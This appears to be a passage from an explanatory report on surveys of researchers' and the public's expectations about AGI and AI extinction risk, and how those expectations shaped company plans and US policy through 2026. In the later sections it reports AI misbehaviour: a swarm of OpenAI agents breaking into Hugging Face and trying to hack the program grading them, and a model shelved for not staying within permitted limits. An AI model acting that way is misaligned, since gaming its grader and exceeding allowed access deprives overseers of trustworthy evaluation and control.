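O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The response rate was 4%, but the result is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about a lesser harm that seems almost certain. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals.

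The 2024 respondents also disagreed about what to do. About 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but 34% were most optimistic about a future with faster AI progress over the next five years, and another 34% about one with slower progress.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey of 241 language models. Their agreement with the researchers' latest median estimate provides almost no additional evidence, because the models learn from text written by people, including reports of the surveys of researchers.

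### What the answers imply about other civilisations

The extinction questions concern only "the human species". Even if the 2024 mean of 18.2% applied to every civilisation that builds AI, it would be far too low to make AI a Great Filter.

The questions on extinction record a researcher's estimate but not the reasons for it, which matter here as much as its size. One researcher may give 90% because she thinks any sufficiently capable AI will escape its makers' control. If she is right, the same thing should happen on other planets. Another may give 90% because he distrusts the companies and governments now competing to build AI, which is not evidence about how another species would handle it.

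The wording also covers futures that could not explain why we see no alien civilizations. One is the future in Grace's 2010 objection, in which the machines go on to settle the galaxy, so a researcher could answer 100% and still agree with her.

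## What does the general public expect?

In 2018 Americans expected human-level AI much sooner than AI researchers did. That June, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 adults how likely human-level AI was to exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers, reported in *High-level machine intelligence* (2019), were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers using the method AI Impacts had used for researchers, and got an even chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016.

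The two groups were given different definitions. AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human", which a machine could do while still being worse than a good professional. They doubted that this difference explained a 35-year gap, partly because a pilot survey in July 2017 had produced similar answers with what they call the researchers' definition. But the pilot wording they quote describes computers that "can operate with the intelligence of an average human being", which is also an easier standard than the one AI Impacts used. The pilot therefore does not show how much of the gap came from the definitions.

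Many respondents may also have been guessing. Half of the answers for 2028 lay between 30% and 70%, and someone with no idea is likely to pick a number near the middle. The median answers from the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were 50% for 2028 and 70% for 2038, almost the same as everyone else's.

### Human-level AI in the 2026 polls

YouGov (2026) came closest to repeating the question. From 31 March to 2 April it asked 1,099 adult US citizens how likely it was that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". Ten per cent said it already is, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely, 27% thought it unlikely, and 19% were not sure. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, people who thought it likely could have expected it next year or in 2300.

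YouGov also asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 activities, and how it will compare in ten years. Each respondent judged 15 of the activities, chosen at random. The table shows the share who rated AI somewhat or much better than professionals.

| Activity | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
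| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Conducting therapy | 10% | 14% |

Americans evidently expect little to change in the next decade. There is no listed activity at which a majority expects AI to outperform professionals by 2036. This seems inconsistent with the 2018 survey, in which the typical respondent gave a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2038, although outperforming a professional is harder than outperforming the median person.

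People do expect AI to take jobs. In the same YouGov survey, 64% thought it would reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expect this within ten years, even though respondents rated AI worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026. Most Americans seem to think employers will replace workers with AI well before it matches them.

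A slight majority also say that AI is developing faster than they expected. Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March, and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast.

Neither that release nor Gallup's article contains any result on AGI, superintelligence or extinction. Nor does CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), which covers 2,064 adults interviewed from 13 to 15 May. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 people from 17 February to 20 March and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July, most of them the same people. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists all its AI questions. They cover AI's effects on 13 areas of life, from household bills to competition with China, but not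 AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

### Have the public and the experts changed places?

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public several of the same questions as its expert panel. One was when an AI model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. The public also expected AI to matter less by 2040 than the experts did. On the panel's ten-point scale of importance, the public's average rating was 7.25, nearer to credit cards (level 7) than to electricity, while the experts' average was 8.06.

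The public was much closer to the experts about the near future. Its median forecast was that the length of task AI could complete that reliably would rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours by the end of 2026, against the experts' 3.4. The public was thus expecting one doubling in a little over eight months. If the horizon went on doubling at that rate, the wait from 3 hours to 8 would be

8.4 × log₂(8 / 3) ≈ 12 months

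and AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. The public's answer was ten years later than that. Either people expect progress to slow down sharply, or they answered the two questions without connecting them. The experts' forecasts imply a slowdown too, but a much milder one.

The evidence about the public is too poor to conclude that it used to expect AGI sooner than experts and now expects it later. The change in experts' expectations is well documented, since the date from AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years. But none of these 2026 polls repeats Zhang and Dafoe's question, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives dates for AGI only from experts and superforecasters. Most people have also probably given no thought to the technical matter of how long a software task takes a skilled programmer.

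Quinnipiac's result gives another reason to distrust the 2018 figures. Half of Americans were surprised by the speed of AI in March 2026, which they should not have been if they had expected machines to outdo the median person by about then. The most likely explanation seems to be that most people had no particular date in mind in 2018 and still have none, in which case their answers depend heavily on what the interviewer asks. They may instead have forgotten what they once expected, or formed new expectations after ChatGPT appeared, but that seems less likely.

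### Could AI end humanity?

Zhang and Dafoe also asked what effect high-level machine intelligence would have on humanity in the long run. They found that 34% of respondents expected it to be harmful, including the 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. The researchers surveyed in 2016 put an average probability of 9% on an extremely bad outcome. The two percentages measure different things, because Zhang and Dafoe's respondents could pick only one outcome. Someone who saw a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of a golden age would probably have picked a good outcome and so not been counted in the 12%.

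Pollsters returned to the subject in 2026. YouGov asked about it in its spring survey, and Quinnipiac did so in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the October results of a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that included extinction in a list of possible risks. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers another poll, from mid-September.

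| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March–April | concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune, September | risk that AI could destroy humanity | about two-thirds see a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
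| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October | risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% see a high risk |

YouGov and Quinnipiac offered similar scales of concern, yet the shares of people who said they were concerned differ by 28 points. Some of the difference comes from people who gave no opinion. YouGov's online form has a "not sure" button, which 18% of respondents chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people who gave an opinion, about 55% were concerned in YouGov's survey and 74% in Quinnipiac's, a gap of roughly 20 points.

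The wording probably accounts for much of the rest. It is much easier to agree that future systems *could potentially threaten* survival, since a threat may come to nothing, than to take seriously the prospect that AI *will* end the human race. Opinion may also have changed in the six months between the polls, during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and several people in the industry gave public warnings. But Quinnipiac found almost no change over that period in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (55% in March and 53% in September).

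These results are hard to compare with the AI researchers' median estimate of 10%, because none of the four questions asked for a probability. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it, given what is at stake. Similarly, one respondent might call a one-in-ten chance "high risk", while another might use the term only for something more likely than not.

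Press reports can add to the exaggeration. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, September 2026) covered a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but people can accept that possibility without being terrified. When YouGov let people choose any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared".

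### How extinction ranks among other worries

Americans worry more about smaller, more immediate harms than about extinction. In the poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that inequality would grow. For extinction, the figure was 33%.

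YouGov's survey shows the same order. In it, 63% of respondents were "very concerned" about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the loss of privacy and 45% about the replacement of jobs. Even the reinforcement of social biases, which ranked last among the 15 harms listed, made 37% very concerned. YouGov asked separately about the end of the human race, and 18% were very concerned about it.

A list like this reminds people of dangers they might never have raised themselves, so each one looks more important than it is in their daily thoughts. Even among AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when O'Donovan and colleagues let them answer in their own words. If the public is similar, very few Americans would mention extinction unprompted.

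In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may therefore have had war or terrorism in mind rather than misaligned AI. But people can have both fears. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

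These comparisons are all between one AI danger and another, so they do not show whether a voter who is very concerned about extinction would give it any weight against inflation or the cost of health care.

### Age, party and use of AI

Young adults are the most negative about AI in general. Gallup reports that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 think it does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Among all adults, the figure is 39%. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of the same age group expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern when they asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Among those aged 18 to 25, 57% chose one of the two highest risk ratings, compared with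 44% of those over 64. The researchers did not ask about AGI or extinction.

Fear of extinction does not follow this pattern. In YouGov's survey, 43% of people under 30 and 43% of those aged 30 to 44 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 48% of those aged 45 to 64 and 44% of those over 64. With only two or three hundred people in each group, these differences are too small to be meaningful. A special fear of extinction is therefore probably not what turned young Americans against AI. Worry about jobs is a likelier cause, since 81% of the youngest generation in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers.

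Political differences were small until recently. Eom and colleagues found that Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI was about equally risky for society. In YouGov's spring survey, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about the end of humanity.

A political divide now seems to be opening as liberals become more worried. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 24% of Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among liberals has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while concern among conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, which may have kept conservative concern from rising but has not visibly reduced it.

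People who use AI often are more hopeful about it. Annenberg divided its summer respondents by how much they had used AI in the past month:

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect a positive effect on the US | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | 54% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 14% | 40% |
| Many times, or almost every day | 29% | 29% |

Using AI may make people less worried about it, or those who dislike AI may avoid it. But familiarity doesn't always go with less concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also far more excited about AI. These questions were about AI in general, so the answers can't show whether regular users are more or less afraid of extinction.

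### How the choice of answers changes the result

The share of Americans who see AI as mostly good ranges from 9% to 42%, depending on who asks.

| Pollster, 2026 | Favourable answer | Share | Share choosing a middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | does more good than harm | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | positive effect on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% |
| YouGov | positive effect on society | 31% | 17% |
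| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | more good than harm in daily life | 34% | not offered |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | good for society | 42% | not offered |

The questions differ in other ways too, but many people say that AI does equal amounts of good and harm when a poll offers that answer. When it doesn't, they have to pick a side. A writer could therefore quote real results from Gallup to show that hardly anybody likes AI, or from ABC News to show that the country is divided.

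This also affects comparisons between the public and experts. In 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 17% of American adults and 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same period and got 42% from its public sample and 57.5% from its experts. The expert figures are nearly the same, but the public figures differ by 25 points. Annenberg's two surveys show no surge in optimism, so differences in the samples or in the available answers more plausibly explain the gap.

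### Polls that campaigns pay for

Campaign groups commission polls to show politicians that voters agree with them. Even when a respected company runs the poll, the campaign can influence the result by choosing the questions, presenting its own arguments first, or publishing only the answers it likes. In January 2025 YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI announced that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans.

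An independent poll makes the first result more credible. Quinnipiac, which has no ties to the campaigns, found in September that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Few people will oppose safety when a pollster asks about it directly, whoever is paying. People can also want stricter rules without fearing extinction. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that even among people who expected AI's effect to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

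Support for a halt is much weaker than support for safety rules. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, and 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted them to slow down. A campaign for a pause could accurately cite the combined 77%, but fewer than half of that group chose a pause. CBS News likewise reported in September that Americans wanted development to slow but not stop.

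### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries and 16% in South Korea.

Ipsos polled 32 countries in 2024, including China, which Pew did not survey. In China, 83% of respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and somewhat more in Britain. The Chinese respondents, who were polled online, were more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole, and may well be more enthusiastic about AI than other people in China.

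Neither question mentions AGI or extinction. A Chinese respondent could like the AI on her phone and still fear what a superintelligence would do. ControlAI's British poll is closer to the subject, but it measured support for a ban, which people may favour because they worry about jobs, distrust the companies or fear for humanity's survival.

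## How did the expectation of AGI soon reach companies, the press and governments?

Until about 2020, most AI researchers thought it was too early to plan for AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI had made building AGI their goal, partly because of their founders' ties to the AI-risk community, but neither knew which methods would work. Experiments with language models then gave them reason to think that much larger versions of existing systems might be enough.

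### From scaling laws to company plans

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, trained models of many sizes to predict the next piece of a text. They measured each model's average error, called its loss, and found that it fell steadily as they spent more computing power on training:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power and *C₀* is a constant. Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much cuts it by about 29%. These gains are small for the money, but the relationship held over such a wide range of computing power that a company could predict how much a bigger model would improve before paying for it.

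The formula did not predict what a model with a given loss could do. That same year, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. It could translate and answer questions after seeing a few examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

Test scores then rose quickly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

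Companies began to describe AGI as something they planned to build. Sam Altman published *Planning for AGI and Beyond* on OpenAI's website in February 2023. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said general intelligence was now Meta's long-term goal, and in 2025 he named the company's new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### The predictions

By early 2025 the heads of most leading AI companies had put a rough date on AGI or something like it.

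| Person | Date | What they predicted | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | October 2023 | AGI | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2023 | AI fairly competitive with people | within five years |
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person | 2025, or within two years |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | superintelligence | possibly in "a few thousand days" |
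| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | AI better than Nobel winners in most fields | possibly as early as 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | AI with all human mental abilities | in five to ten years |

Two thousand days after Altman's essay falls in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. Altman and Amodei both added that it could take longer, which makes their predictions hard to prove wrong. Musk was more definite, but 2025 ended without the system he had described. Amodei also predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fifteen months later he claimed only that it wrote most of the code at major AI companies.

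Some people on the list formed their expectations before scaling succeeded. Legg had been forecasting AGI for around 2028 since at least 2011, when few of his colleagues would have agreed. The success of large models made his view respectable and gave other executives a reason to adopt a similar one.

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it might fail. On 6 September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI claimed to have met the first deadline. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

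OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and people had helped with more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. An intern who needs that much help may still be useful, but the researcher OpenAI plans for 2028 would have to choose promising questions and notice its own mistakes. Reaching the first milestone is little evidence that it could do either.

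### Doubts inside the industry

Some people in the industry were more skeptical. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, dismissed companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones as meaningless "benchmark hacking". He proposed watching for a jump in economic growth instead. In August Altman said AGI was not a very useful term because people defined it in so many ways. In October Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, said AGI was about a decade away.

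In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that progress on AI agents had been slow. Four months later his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the next year would be decisive. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang thinks that AI no longer lacks raw intelligence and mainly needs context and practical know-how. He expects AI to automate AI research soon because he thinks such research takes less intellect than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

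Wang was relying on Claude's proof of the hypothesis, but nobody had yet verified that proof, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Even if the proof is correct, Zuckerberg's complaint could still hold, because agents working in an office or a laboratory often get slower and vaguer feedback than a computer gives on a proof. The know-how that Wang treats as a remaining detail could take the longest to acquire.

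### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting anyone with an internet connection try a large language model. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023. Journalists now had a large audience for stories about where such systems might lead.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter that Bailey and Garrett later cited. It called on companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they refused. Early signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter covered propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control, so people may have signed it without fearing extinction.

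No leading company paused, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought a pause made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but governments could also have used the time to write laws, which Amodei now says are slow to pass.

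A week after the pause letter, Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine that a six-month pause was far too short and that governments should shut down all large training runs. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, people in the briefing room laughed.

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. On 1 May 2023, the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world repeated the story.

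On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a single sentence saying the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament.

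The statement spread widely partly because signing it committed people to so little. It included no date, probability or policy, so someone who thought that AGI was a century away and that the chance of extinction was 1% could sign it alongside someone who expected AGI and extinction within the decade. It showed that the heads of the three companies took the danger seriously enough to say so publicly, but not how soon they expected AGI.

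### Two forecasts and a call for a ban

Leopold Aschenbrenner supplied a date. OpenAI had dismissed him from its safety team in April 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays running to 165 pages. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", using what he called effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in how efficiently programs use it. If computing power grows by *c* factors of ten and efficiency by *a*, the total growth is

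10^(c + a)

For the four years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner expected *c* to be between 2 and 3 and *a* to be between 1 and 3. His best guess for the sum was about 5, or 100,000-fold growth. He estimated that growth of roughly this size separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a bright high-school student. He thought another increase of that size, together with changes that turned chatbots into agents, could produce a system able to replace an AI researcher. Millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in a year.

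Past trends supported Aschenbrenner's forecast of growth in computing power well. His comparison of models with children is weaker, because nobody has shown that equal growth in effective compute produces equal steps in ability. GPT-4 could answer factual questions on far more subjects than any student, but it failed at some tasks a child could do. Scaling might continue exactly as he expected and still not produce a model that could replace a researcher by 2027.

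Aschenbrenner's essays reached investors and politicians as well as engineers. Ivanka Trump recommended them to her followers that September. He also started an investment fund based on his forecast, and by the following summer it was managing more than $1.5 billion.

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, appeared in April 2025 and told a similar story month by month. China, trying to catch up with the fictional American company that leads the race, steals one of its models. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

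A film about the scenario drew millions of viewers on YouTube. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When the interviewer asked whether the United States might have to pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause too. That concern could lead readers who take the scenario seriously to favor racing China over pausing.

Its critics attacked both the story and the mathematics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published that April, that organisations adopt even powerful inventions slowly, over decades, and that this gives people time to adapt. In June the blogger titotal examined the timeline model behind the scenario. In one version, AI's time horizon doubles again and again, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T*, then infinitely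 many doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With *T* at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months. The starting point hardly matters, because the model goes from a horizon of a few seconds to a thousand years in that time. Titotal objected that the choice of curve had largely determined the result in advance. The AI 2027 team accepted some of his criticisms and revised the model, but defended the curve's general shape, arguing that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them would also have no fixed limit.

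In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another statement. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again. This time people from well outside technology signed too, including Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Over 100,000 people signed within weeks, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

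### Governments before 2026

The extinction statement had an early effect in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited governments and companies to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In a speech the week before, he spoke of humanity losing control to superintelligence, but told people not to lose sleep over it. At the summit, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed on a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration didn't mention AGI or extinction. Britain and the United States each created an institute to test new models.

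Other politicians treated AGI as a prize. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. President Trump did not adopt that plan, but three days after taking office in January 2025 he signed an order making it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). At the next major summit, in Paris that February, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety.

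Trump kept to this position in June 2026, when he credited America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (The White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

### When the companies asked to slow down

Amodei had begun the year with a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warned that superhuman AI could severely damage civilisation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He did not make slowing down the centre of his public case until September, with *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

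Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

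Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so the evaluators could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that he did not want to halt training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

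Many people who build AI had reached a similar view. An open letter by employees of AI companies, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch, and Amodei linked to it in his essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk also endorsed the call, but he doubted that research would slow and thought companies might instead keep new abilities from the public. That would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

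In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable ones. At the end of that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits during internal tests. By 19 November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* was listing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the new releases. Wang wrote that Meta had also delayed its Muse model for months. The companies lost time and money through these delays, which makes the delays better evidence of real concern than a signature. But OpenAI was reacting to systems that had already misbehaved, and it would have had reason to do so even if it thought AGI was decades away.

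Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked share prospectus that also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to disclose every serious risk, so the warning alone does not show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

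### What limits do they want?

In November both companies became more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, attributes the idea to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. A company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold and, at the first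 one, that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the loss in the scaling laws, so OpenAI is proposing to limit AI using the same quantity that first led companies to build bigger models.

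Perplexity is easy to compare only if everyone uses the same text and divides it up the same way. It may also miss some dangers, because developers can train a model to act as an agent, or to hack, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI accepts that companies would need other tests as well.

### Trump's new name for AI

Trump rejected the call to slow down. He answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

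Within days Trump was using the AI-risk community's most alarming term, "super intelligence". In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he called for the United States to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. The next day Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on the dangers of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, also addressed the council that day and used the new term.

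On 29 September Trump made the change official with an order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. He tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever the law allows. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the new term. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so the new term also applies to a program that recommends films.

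The order describes today's systems as amplifying human ingenuity and contains no prediction that machines will soon surpass people in nearly every domain. The government adopted the name before deciding what it should mean, and Trump gave his officials 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

The same day, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six leaders as Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the safeguards, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems.

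The accord repeats part of Amodei's first step, but Trump did not agree to the speed limits in Amodei's second step. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and provides for no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

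Trump seems to believe that AI will decide which country is strongest. He told the White House gathering that there would be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place. That resembles Aschenbrenner's view of the race with China, and it would explain why Trump refuses to slow down. He could believe this without expecting AGI by any particular date or thinking that the winner might lose control of the AI it has built.

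### Talks with China

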